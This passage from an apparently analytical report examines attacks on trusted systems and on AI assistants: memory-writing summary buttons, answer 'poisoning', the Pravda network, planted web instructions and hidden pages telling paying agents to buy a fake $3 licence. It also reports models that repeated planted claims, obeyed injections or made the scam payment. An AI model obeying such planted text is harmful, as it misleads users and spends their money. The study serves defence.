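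The dates here come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024). Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021, followed by others. In spring 2022, other accounts, which were probably fake, began complaining about slow progress and demanding a new maintainer. Collin, the existing maintainer, replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. By the end of the year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor, hidden in files that looked like ordinary test data.

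Jia Tan earned trust through a record of good, largely genuine work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. Przymus and Durieux found only eight malicious changes to XZ Utils. They found that most of the contributions were to documentation and translations, which build credibility without attracting close review. One engineer working full-time at $150,000 a year for the 29 months from first patch to discovery would have cost about $360,000. The true figure is unknown and could be much lower.

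The attacker apparently gained nothing from this work. The backdoor would have let them run commands on affected servers without logging in, but it reached only test versions of major Linux systems, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 because remote logins were using more processor time than they should. The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as averting a large-scale security catastrophe.

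Freund found the backdoor by luck, but a proposed change to another component would also have defeated the attack. Cox reports that developers of systemd, the Linux component through which XZ Utils reached the login software, wanted to stop loading XZ Utils automatically. They were trimming unnecessary dependencies and knew nothing of the backdoor. One security researcher speculates that the proposal made the attacker hurry. Reducing what a trusted component can reach protects users even when nobody suspects its maintainer.

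Other projects have since cut dependencies too, and developers have written tools for auditing what Linux distributions ship. It is hard to tell whether these changes have reduced such attacks, because a patient attacker who is still behaving well looks like any other volunteer. Within weeks, two software foundations warned of a similar failed takeover attempt at another project, in an alert that Openwall (2024) relayed.

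#### Stealing a maintainer's trust

In March 2026, attackers reached users of Axios, a very popular JavaScript package, by deceiving its lead maintainer, who already had the trust they needed. The Hacker News' *UNC1069 Social Engineering of Axios* (2026) describes how North Korean hackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, with channels where supposed colleagues shared posts. The maintainer's own account of the attack, copied in Solar Designer's *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), confirms that they then gained access to his computer. The malicious versions of Axios stayed up for roughly three hours, according to Techzine.

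The attackers had to research one person carefully, but they didn't have to contribute to Axios for two years first. AI could make the slower approach easier too. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models can generate believable contributions at low cost. An attacker would still have to wait for a reputation to grow, but could build one in fifty projects at once and use whichever succeeded.

### Browser extensions

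Browser extensions add features such as blocking advertisements or saving articles. People judge an extension once, when they install it, by its place in an official store, its ratings and its number of users. The browser then updates it automatically, so a new owner inherits the old owner's users without having to persuade any of them.

Inheriting users' trust can be cheap. In 2014 the Indian blogger Amit Agarwal described selling a Chrome extension with more than 30,000 users for a four-figure sum, or at most about 33 cents per user. The buyer soon used it to insert advertising into the pages users visited. Others have rented access instead. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2021 that the company Infatica offered developers $15 to $45 a month per 1,000 users to include code that routed strangers' internet traffic through those users' browsers. The Great Suspender, an extension with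 about two million users, got a new owner in 2020, and Google removed it in February 2021 because it contained malware.

Attackers who hijack a browser extension spend even less. In December 2024, an employee of the security company Cyberhaven fell for an email that imitated a warning from Google's extension store. This gave the attackers the access they needed to publish a malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension, which had about 400,000 users. They targeted the accounts that businesses use to buy Facebook advertising. Cyberhaven removed the malicious version after about a day.

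Google has since restricted extensions from running code downloaded after review, and Chrome asks users for approval again if an update needs broader permissions. These measures make a takeover less useful, but they don't stop a buyer who stays within the permissions users have already granted, which for many popular extensions include reading every page the user visits.

### Fake reviews on Amazon

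Product ratings influence people, so they are a closer parallel to AI recommendations than signatures and update systems, which lead software to skip a check. The best evidence on how sellers corrupt ratings is *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio. They joined the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers, identified about 1,500 products and tracked their ratings and sales.

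Usually, a shopper bought the product at full price, posted a five-star review and received a refund from the seller through PayPal, sometimes with a few extra dollars. The review looked authentic because the purchase was real. Each review also cost the seller less than the refund, because Amazon passed most of the purchase price back to the seller. For a hypothetical $20 item with $6 in Amazon fees and $5 in production costs, each review would cost the seller about $11.

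Ratings and review counts rose while Amazon sellers were buying reviews. A temporary change in Amazon's enforcement allowed He et al. to show that the manipulation itself substantially increased sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that fake reviews mostly helped poor products and were not just advertising for good ones. The buyers who left those one-star reviews had relied on the rating and learned only after buying that the product was poor.

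Amazon deleted a large share of the suspicious reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, and by then the seller had made the extra sales. Amazon has also sued the administrators of thousands of Facebook groups, and a US rule that took effect in October 2024 lets the Federal Trade Commission seek fines for buying or selling fake reviews. Faster deletion would probably do more than lawsuits or fines, because it shortens the time in which a purchased review can earn back its cost.

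### How payment cards contained fraud

Abuse of a widely trusted system can be controlled, and payment cards are the main evidence for this. According to the European Central Bank's reports on card fraud, losses on cards issued in the single euro payments area fell from 3.8 cents per €100 spent in 2012 to 2.8 cents in 2021, although annual spending grew from about €3.5 trillion to €5.4 trillion. A later report with the European Banking Authority, compiled on a different basis, gave 3.1 cents for the first half of 2023.

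The United States did less well. The Federal Reserve found that debit card fraud cost about 17.5 cents per $100 spent in 2021, and that the rate had risen over the previous decade. Even so, cardholders on both continents can pay in an unfamiliar shop without investigating it first.

Chip cards greatly reduced counterfeit card fraud. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip uses a secret key to compute a new code for each payment, so a copied code won't work for another. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at US merchants with chip readers was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Thieves moved to online payments, which don't use the chip, and by 2021 online fraud made up about 84% of European card fraud by value. European rules now require a second proof of identity for many online payments.

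Banks also check nearly every transaction. Their software compares each payment with the customer's usual spending and can decline it or ask for confirmation before the money leaves. Because software does this checking instead of customers, v, the checking rate in the inspection game, stays high even when customers never examine a receipt. When a fraudulent payment gets through, the cardholder may spot it on a statement, and the bank can often take the money back and learn from the error.

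Liability rules gave banks a reason to pay for all this. US law limits a credit-card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. From October 2015, card networks also encouraged merchants to install chip readers by making those without them responsible for most counterfeit fraud in their shops. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) compares American and British banks. American banks had to refund customers who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could usually leave the loss with the customer. The British banks grew careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security than the American banks.

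Card fraud statistics leave out the cost of monitoring and the honest purchases that banks wrongly decline. They also largely exclude scams that trick victims into making bank transfers themselves. Criminals have turned to these scams as cards became harder to abuse, so fraud per euro spent on cards can fall even if people's total losses to fraud do not.

### What carries over to AI

In all four cases of abuse, attackers spent money or time on a trust signal that let them past a check, roughly in proportion to the value of the access it offered. A buyer might pay a few hundred dollars to get one malware campaign past Windows, while attackers seeking access to servers around the world worked for more than two years. These cases support the claim that attackers target what people rely on, but they don't show how often this happens, because they are famous for being abused and nobody keeps a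 list of trusted systems that criminals ignored.

Cards differ from the other cases more in who checked for abuse than in how much people trusted them. A card issuer sees every payment before it takes effect, can refuse it, and often bears the loss if it approves a fraudulent one. A certificate authority checks an applicant once, usually doesn't see what the applicant later signs, and doesn't compensate victims if that turns out to be malware. Amazon sees every review, but it took months to act on many of them.

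An AI provider has some of the card issuer's advantages. One model serves many users, so the provider can monitor all of them for the same attack and protect everyone with a single update, without new hardware. But an attacker who finds a working method first can also use it against many users. The malicious Axios release was available for three hours, and a popular assistant compromised for that long could reach far more people than the developers who use one package.

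Slanted answers are also harder to notice than false ratings. Everyone who opens an Amazon listing sees the same stars, so outside researchers could follow 1,500 products. An assistant tailors its answers, so two people who ask about headphones may get different recommendations for good reasons. A provider could search its logs for a sudden shift towards one brand, much as a bank looks for unusual spending. But users can't report a slant they never notice, so the provider has few examples for training such a monitor, and it may not bear the loss that slanted answers cause.

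Attacking AI systems may also take less effort. The criminals in the earlier cases had to acquire the trust signal themselves, and they lost it when they were caught. Jia Tan spent over two years building a reputation that became useless within a day of its exposure. When an assistant repeats a planted claim, users trust the claim because they trust the assistant, and the attacker has only had to publish a web page. This may be partly why companies now pay to promote themselves to AI assistants.

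An attacker can try the same page on every system that searches the web. If a planted text has a 10% chance of working on each of five assistants, and the chances are independent, it has a 41% chance of working on at least one. An attacker who fails loses little, since making a new page takes much less effort than getting a new certificate or spending another two years as a volunteer. Providers could change this by giving more weight to sources with an established record, but attackers would then have a reason to buy or hijack those sources, as they did with browser extensions.

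## Who is paying to change what AI assistants say?

Ordinary companies are behind much of the documented effort to influence AI assistants. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported on links in email traffic that open an assistant with a request already typed in. Over 60 days, they found 50 distinct requests meant to change what the assistant remembered. The requests came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products. The businesses spanned 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

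### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Most of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one gives the assistant a pre-filled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The reader gets a real summary, so nothing seems wrong. Some companies wanted only to be cited in future, while the most aggressive tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising copy, including product features, in the assistant's memory.

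Free tools helped the practice spread. Microsoft traced it to products such as CiteMET, which supplies ready-made code for the buttons. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names another, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links with a click. Their makers advertise both tools as a search-marketing "growth hack" for language models.

Memory lets a company profit repeatedly from planting one instruction. Suppose 1,000 people click a button, 5% of their assistants store the company's instruction, and each of those 50 users later asks six relevant questions. The company gets 300 slanted answers. If the instruction lasted for only one conversation, it would affect at most 50 conversations, all with people already reading the company's website. A stored instruction can influence someone later, when they are comparing suppliers and ready to buy. Checking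 the original summary wouldn't help these users, because the instruction is in the assistant's memory settings, which they may never open.

Other people may also be able to exploit the entry. Many of the websites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers post there. A fraudster could then benefit from a company's button without adding anything to the assistant's memory.

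The study counted attempts, so it doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry, or whether anyone bought something different as a result. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several reported tricks no longer work on its own Copilot. The study may have undercounted attempts, because the researchers looked only at links in email and would have missed buttons whose links nobody had emailed.

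### From search spam to paid answers

Website owners have long tried to manipulate search engines in similar ways. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that white text on a white background, which machines can read but people can't see, was a search trick 25 years ago and has now appeared in a US court filing. Marketers also learned to place their material on other, trusted websites just to exploit those sites' rankings, and Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) describes a 2024 rule against this.

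The equivalent trade for AI is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Its practitioners try to get AI systems to retrieve, cite or summarise their clients' material. Some of this is harmless, such as making accurate product details easier to find. But the same methods work for false material, and in China people call the abusive version "poisoning".

In March 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) showed how AI models' answers can be manipulated to promote a product. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider used a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site to promote a device called the Apollo-9, which did not exist. The program produced reviews by fictional customers and endorsements by fictional experts. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that a little over ten fake articles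 were enough for two AI models to rank the device highly within days.

#### What it costs

Caixin Global also found companies paying to shape the AI answers investors get. A GEO executive said listed companies and their public relations firms meet GEO vendors before earnings releases. The vendors record how AI models currently answer investors' likely questions, write material that supports the client's preferred account, and post it where the models will find it. Some clients want to bury bad news about themselves, and others want to spread bad news about competitors.

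The service costs about 50,000 yuan (roughly $7,300) a quarter. For someone who owns 1% of a company worth 5 billion yuan, a rise of 0.1% in the share price would cover the fee. Vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI model about the earnings will see the tailored version. That is a sales promise, and even if it is true, investors who see a flattering answer may not buy shares.

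Estimates of the size of the whole market differ widely. Miller's *AI Manipulation* puts the worldwide market at $1.01 billion for 2025 and counts more than 50 companies. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites the research firm iiMedia, which put the Chinese market alone at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in the same year. The Chinese market can't be larger than the worldwide one, so the two estimates must cover different things. Neither separates honest marketing from deception. The growth is more believable than the totals, since iiMedia reports a 67% rise in 2025 and other forecasters also expect rapid growth.

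#### Enforcement

The risk of punishment seems low. Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, and Google can drop an offending page from its results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google made this explicit in May 2026 without adding new rules. In August, after discussions with the European Commission, Google announced it would adjust how it enforces its site reputation rule in Europe. Google worries that a broad reading of EU competition law could stop it from acting against real manipulation.

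*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators warned about AI data poisoning after the CCTV broadcast. But a law professor told Caixin Global that Chinese advertising and competition laws were written for traditional media and leave liability and penalties for GEO abuse unsettled. The fines described in *China cracks down on AI imposters as DeepSeek, ChatGPT copycats proliferate* (Li, 2026) were imposed on companies for a different offence, imitating popular AI services.

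### False support numbers

Fraudsters can also profit from planted answers, even without a product to sell. One method is to publish a false customer-service number for a well-known company and wait for its customers to call. In August 2025, The Washington Post described a traveller who found a false number for a cruise line in Google's AI summary, called it, and gave his card details to an impostor. Whoever posted the number may not have been targeting AI, since fraudsters were posting such numbers long before chatbots existed.

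In December 2025, the security company Aurascape found that scammers had placed fake phone numbers for airline reservations on hacked government and university websites, and on services such as YouTube and Yelp. The scammers wrote the text as answers to questions travellers were likely to ask. Google's AI summaries and the AI search engine Perplexity repeated some of the numbers.

Nobody knows how much money people lose by calling scammers' phone numbers that they got from AI answers. The FBI recorded nearly $1.5 billion in reported US losses to tech-support fraud in 2024, but that figure doesn't show how many victims found the number that way. In many of these frauds, the scammer contacts the victim first.

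False phone numbers also undermine the bookkeeper's call to a supplier to confirm new bank details. If she asks an AI assistant for the supplier's number and gets a planted one, the fraudster answers and confirms the details. The call protects her only if she takes the number from a record that predates the suspicious invoice, such as an old contract.

### How much planted text is enough?

Sometimes a single web page is enough to change what AI assistants say. The BBC journalist made chatbots praise his hot-dog eating by publishing a false article on his personal website, which he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* doesn't get much traffic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes and that hardly anyone searches for the topic, which made it easy to dominate.

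The neuroscientist Almira Osmanović Thunström invented a disease called "Bixonomania". SEE Check, a fact-checking network, reports that the paper describing it listed authors at a "Department of Advanced Human Trickery" and stated in its first paragraph that the disease did not exist. Language models still repeated the claims about the disease, and researchers then cited the fake paper in a real medical paper. Osmanović Thunström suspects that they asked an AI system for rare conditions, saw that the reference looked legitimate, and never read it. If so, they checked only the paper's appearance, which she controlled.

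The hot-dog contest, the disease and the Apollo-9 were all made up, so no accurate pages existed for the false ones to compete with. Changing what an assistant says about a famous bank would probably take much more text. But a marketer can often find a question that few people have written about, such as which booking software suits a small dental practice in Leeds. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic with few reliable sources, where a search returns whatever else is available.

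### The Pravda network

Data voids are central to a dispute about Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by the news-rating company NewsGuard, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Yet one of its English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. NewsGuard concludes that the articles are meant for AI systems. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

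A tiny audience suggests that a campaign is meant to influence AI assistants, but doesn't prove it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Publishing millions of articles that few people read could also serve that purpose.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request intended to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. For example, six of the chatbots accepted that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine.

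In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues gave four chatbots 13 prompts, repeating each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 8% of answers, and most of those answers treated the claim as unverified or disputed.

#### Why the results differ

The two studies scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. The reply "unconfirmed reports say he banned it" would probably count as misinformation under NewsGuard's rule but not under the one Alyukov and colleagues used.

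NewsGuard's malign prompts also raised its figure. If, hypothetically, those prompts produced falsehoods 60% of the time and the other two kinds 20% of the time, the average would be about 33%, but a user with an honest question would face a much lower rate. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues left out, and it published its results almost seven weeks before they ran their tests. In that time, developers could have fixed some of the failures, and fact-checkers could have written about the claims.

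Alongside the audit, NewsGuard launched a service to protect AI companies from such material, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The other study's 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, so different prompts could have changed the result considerably.

#### Grooming or gaps?

The studies also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues found that all 34 answers citing Pravda came from narrow prompts, either adapted from NewsGuard's or written to match obscure Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers to questions about widely debunked claims cited the network. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they can't find better sources, and that successful grooming would have shown up across all kinds of prompts.

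This is good evidence about when the network succeeds, but weaker evidence about whether anyone is trying to manipulate chatbots, because an attacker would also expect to do best on topics that few other sources cover. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But copying takes so little effort that the network may not need to select topics. If it republishes everything, some of its articles will fill data voids by chance.

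Citations can't show whether the network has influenced training, either. A citation shows that a chatbot found a page while searching. A model that learned the same claim in training could repeat it without citing anything.

The 5% figure is probably more accurate for an ordinary user, and even that may be too high, because few people ask about obscure Kremlin claims. The average is much less reassuring for someone who does ask about one, perhaps after seeing it on social media.

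### Later tests

The wording of the question matters in other studies too. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, investigated how often chatbots refer to Russian state media. According to Odessa Journal, about 18% of answers referred to Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources, including about 25% of answers to malicious prompts and just over 10% of answers to neutral ones. Few of these references led to the Pravda network. ISD's *Link by link* reports that popular models rarely cite it.

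Some gaps close once people write about them. In a small check described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims from NewsGuard's audit and linked to fact-checkers. An attacker who relies on gaps therefore has to keep finding new ones.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that new gaps are easy to find. Researchers at the British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes the foundation as a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Miller, who co-wrote the study, reports that 16.6% of the 3,000 answers met its test for supporting or amplifying a claim. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that only 52% rebutted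 the claim outright. A critic, in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about made-up stories, but objects that this doesn't show that Russia deliberately rigged websites to influence them.

The Global Disinformation Index's October study, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), tested AI assistants only on claims that mainstream outlets had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers, though many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

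| Test | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims, including malign prompts | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts, both broad and narrow | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Miller and co-authors, 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 16.6% |
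| GDI, 2026 | Claims in known data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims in known data voids | Presenting the claim as true | 20–34% |

These figures support Alyukov and colleagues' point that gaps make chatbots vulnerable, and they show that newer models can still fail where those gaps exist. They can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse, because the questions and scoring changed each time.

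Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, compared with 30 without the list. But the number of answers agreeing with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but the result fits NewsGuard's warning that the same stories also reach chatbots through the outlets that Pravda copies. Developers can also filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded Pravda and other sanctioned domains and added checks on Russian-language text, so even a network with almost no readers can create work for defenders.

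### What does the spending follow?

Much of this activity happens because it takes little money or effort. The memory buttons are free, the hot-dog article took 20 minutes, and Pravda mostly copies what others have written. Such attempts are worthwhile even if they almost never succeed, so people will keep making them even if most users check answers carefully. More checking would therefore reduce the harm from planted answers without greatly reducing the number of attempts.

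Paid services are better evidence of demand, because clients pay only if they expect something in return. The vendors in Caixin Global's report promise exposure, measured by the share of investors who will see the client's version. This suggests that audience size matters. Reliance presumably matters too, since a tailored answer is worth little if investors go on to read the company's accounts. But the number of people using AI for research and their dependence on it are growing together, so growth in the market can't show how much each one matters.

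Prices could help show whether reliance attracts spending. In the market for code-signing certificates, a good reputation with Windows doubled a certificate's price, which showed how much buyers would pay to get past a check. If vendors of generative engine optimization (GEO) charged more to reach people who seldom verify answers than to reach the same number who usually do, that would be similar evidence.

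The Pravda network is a poor example of attackers targeting AI systems because people rely on them. It began in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its founders can't have been responding to people's trust in chatbots. That trust may have encouraged the network's later growth, but so may the low cost of adding sites.

Attackers also do not seem to be waiting for AI to become reliable. Hicham Yezza, a data scientist at the BBC, told SEE Check that people increasingly use and trust AI tools that are "still being unreliable". A company that wants an assistant to recommend it needs the assistant to be popular and trusted, and an assistant can be both while making many mistakes.

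## Are criminals investing in attacks on AI agents?

The companies that plant instructions in assistants' memories mostly want to be recommended, while a thief usually wants an agent to take an action, such as sending money or copying out a file of passwords. That is harder, because the agent has to follow the instructions, complete the task and get past any check. If people's reliance on agents is making this effort worthwhile, we would expect criminals to be investing money and time in it.

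### What would count as investment?

The number of attacks is the easiest sign to measure and the least informative, because one person can paste the same hidden sentence into a thousand pages in an afternoon. The history of certificates, software projects and browser extensions suggests some better signs:

- **Custom tools.** Somebody builds software for attacking AI systems, or adapts an attack to a particular product.
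- **Prices.** Criminals pay for such tools, as malware gangs paid Fox Tempest thousands of dollars for signatures.
- **Patient preparation.** Attackers work for weeks or months before they can earn anything, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils.
- **Choice of targets.** Attacks concentrate on agents that can make payments or reach valuable data.
- **Repetition after success.** Attackers keep using and improving a method that has made them money.

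Repeating an attack after it succeeds is the most convincing of these signs, because a curious student might build a tool, but few people keep running an attack that earns them nothing. It is also the hardest sign for outsiders to observe.

Much of what the press reports as criminal interest in AI is about criminals using AI against ordinary targets. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found a 67% rise in talk of AI agents on criminal forums. Sellers there offered a hacking tool that runs on stolen keys to AI services. The owner of a stolen key may have to pay the bill, but nobody has deceived the AI system, which is doing what the person using it asks.

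Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports an increase since January 2026 in offers to hire or partner with specialists who can help criminals use AI. Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it associated with malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. So criminals are spending money and effort on AI as a tool. This matters for attacks on other people's agents mainly because it could make those attacks cheaper to produce.

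### Planted instructions on the public web

Two research groups have searched the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems. Both used Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages.

Google's researchers searched monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages for telltale phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage fit the page's subject or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results. They found a small number of attempts to steal data and several pages with commands to delete every file on the reader's computer. One site had text meant to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading.

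The researchers repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google gives no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

The malicious cases also showed little skill. Security researchers had published working data-theft prompts in 2025 that any attacker could have copied for free, but Google saw no significant use of them. An attacker serious about making money this way would presumably have started with those prompts.

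Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, provide the counts that Google leaves out. They searched about half of the October 2025 archive (1.2 billion addresses) for 3,963 phrases and added matches from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines. Two reviewers checked the 31,206 matches, grouping similar ones, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions.

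In the Common Crawl sample, about one page in 124,000 contained a planted instruction, so an agent that read 100 random pages a day would come across one about every three and a half years. But real agents don't read at random, and an attacker can use search-engine tricks to bring them to a page.

The researchers also sorted the instructions by apparent aim. Some have more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

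| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts (roughly, separate websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Very few of these instructions would earn a thief anything. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine targeted the AI system's own instructions and only four targeted secrets. Another 157 instructions were counted as disruption and included commands such as deleting a database, which would hurt the victim without paying the attacker. Many of the rest look like attempts by site owners to keep AI companies from copying their pages. About 78% of the instructions were in material published by the site's operator,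 and only 1.4% were in comments and other user posts, where a stranger might plant an attack on somebody else's site.

54 templates account for 95% of the instructions. The most common one, which tells the AI system to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times. This repetition could come from criminals reusing methods that work, or from people copying jokes and deterrents they have seen elsewhere. The age of the pages suggests copying. Khodayari and colleagues looked for year-old versions of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of those they found already had a planted instruction. An attacker who was tracking the results would probably have changed the text or moved on.

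#### Do the planted instructions work?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different instructions from their collection by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). Small models reading plain text followed it most often, at 8%, while closed commercial models followed it in five of 800 runs (0.6%).

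Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the markup that shows a passage was hidden. The results for the other formats somewhat overstate the models' resistance to the attack, because they include runs in which the model failed to produce a summary. Complete web pages were too long for some of the models, and the error rate was 20% for HTML pages and 26% for raw server responses. In six runs, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

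These rates apply to instructions people have actually planted, most of which are crude, and a skilled attacker could do better. Even a low rate can be enough, since the attacker broke even at a success rate of 0.56% in the most favourable of the invented cases earlier, with capable agents and light checking. But altering a summary is much easier than getting an agent to complete a payment, and the study did not test agents that could act.

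Both scans would also tend to miss the attackers who had invested most. The searches depended on known phrases, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A website can also show its planted text only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else. The scans are therefore good evidence that crude attacks for profit are rare on the open web, but much weaker evidence that skilled attacks are rare.

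### Pages that try to get paid

Security companies, which look specifically for criminals, began in 2026 to find planted instructions with a clear commercial purpose. In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 techniques for building them, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. One case, which Unit 42 called the first of its kind to be observed, was a scam page with hidden text meant to get an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it.

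This case fits the reliance argument unusually well. A fraudster gains from deceiving an AI reviewer only if the platform acts on the reviewer's decision, and gains more if no person checks the advertisement afterwards. The same hidden text would be worth much less to the fraudster if the AI only drafted notes for a human reviewer.

In April, the security company Forcepoint found web pages designed to take money from AI agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one page that contained the full details of a PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for an agent able to pay. Another steered agents to a donation link. A third instruction, found on many sites, seemed intended to test which AI systems would obey, perhaps to prepare for a more harmful attack.

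Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues' results weaken that inference, because harmless instructions also spread through shared templates. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

#### The three-dollar licence

A July report by the security company Zscaler, the original source for the cryptocurrency pages that Mascellino described, describes attackers who prepared more. One website posed as documentation for programming software. Its owner had filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly when a programmer, or a programmer's agent, looked up a related error. In hidden text, the owner told agents that fixing the error required a $3 licence and directed them to a card payment page or a cryptocurrency address. The site produced a fake licence key in return for a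 cryptocurrency payment.

The same attacker had ten repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and each linked to a similar website. The websites' subjects included visa applications, restaurant bookings and limited-edition trainers. These choices suggest the attacker was picking targets, since somebody who asks an agent to book a restaurant may well have given it a way to pay. The low price may also be deliberate, because many owners would let an agent spend $3 without asking. Still, the ten websites and some code probably took days or weeks, far less than the two years Jia Tan spent.

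Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and tested it with 26 models, using no real money. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. A second website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it first. Two models accepted the fake site under some conditions, but none did when they could also see the real one, so a source the attacker doesn't control helps models as it helps people.

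Nobody has shown that an agent lost money to these pages. The cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the requested amount, so Zscaler suspects the attacker had used the address in earlier attacks. The page also displayed the payment request to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person.

That uncertainty can disappear as a story spreads. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents. Its entry on the campaigns Zscaler reported, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that says they resulted in financial losses. Anyone using that entry to count thefts from agents would include one that Zscaler never reported.

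### Malicious skills

Attackers can also publish a harmful skill for agents and wait for people to install it. The security company ESET (2026) scanned skills from popular repositories between March and May. The number it had scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000.

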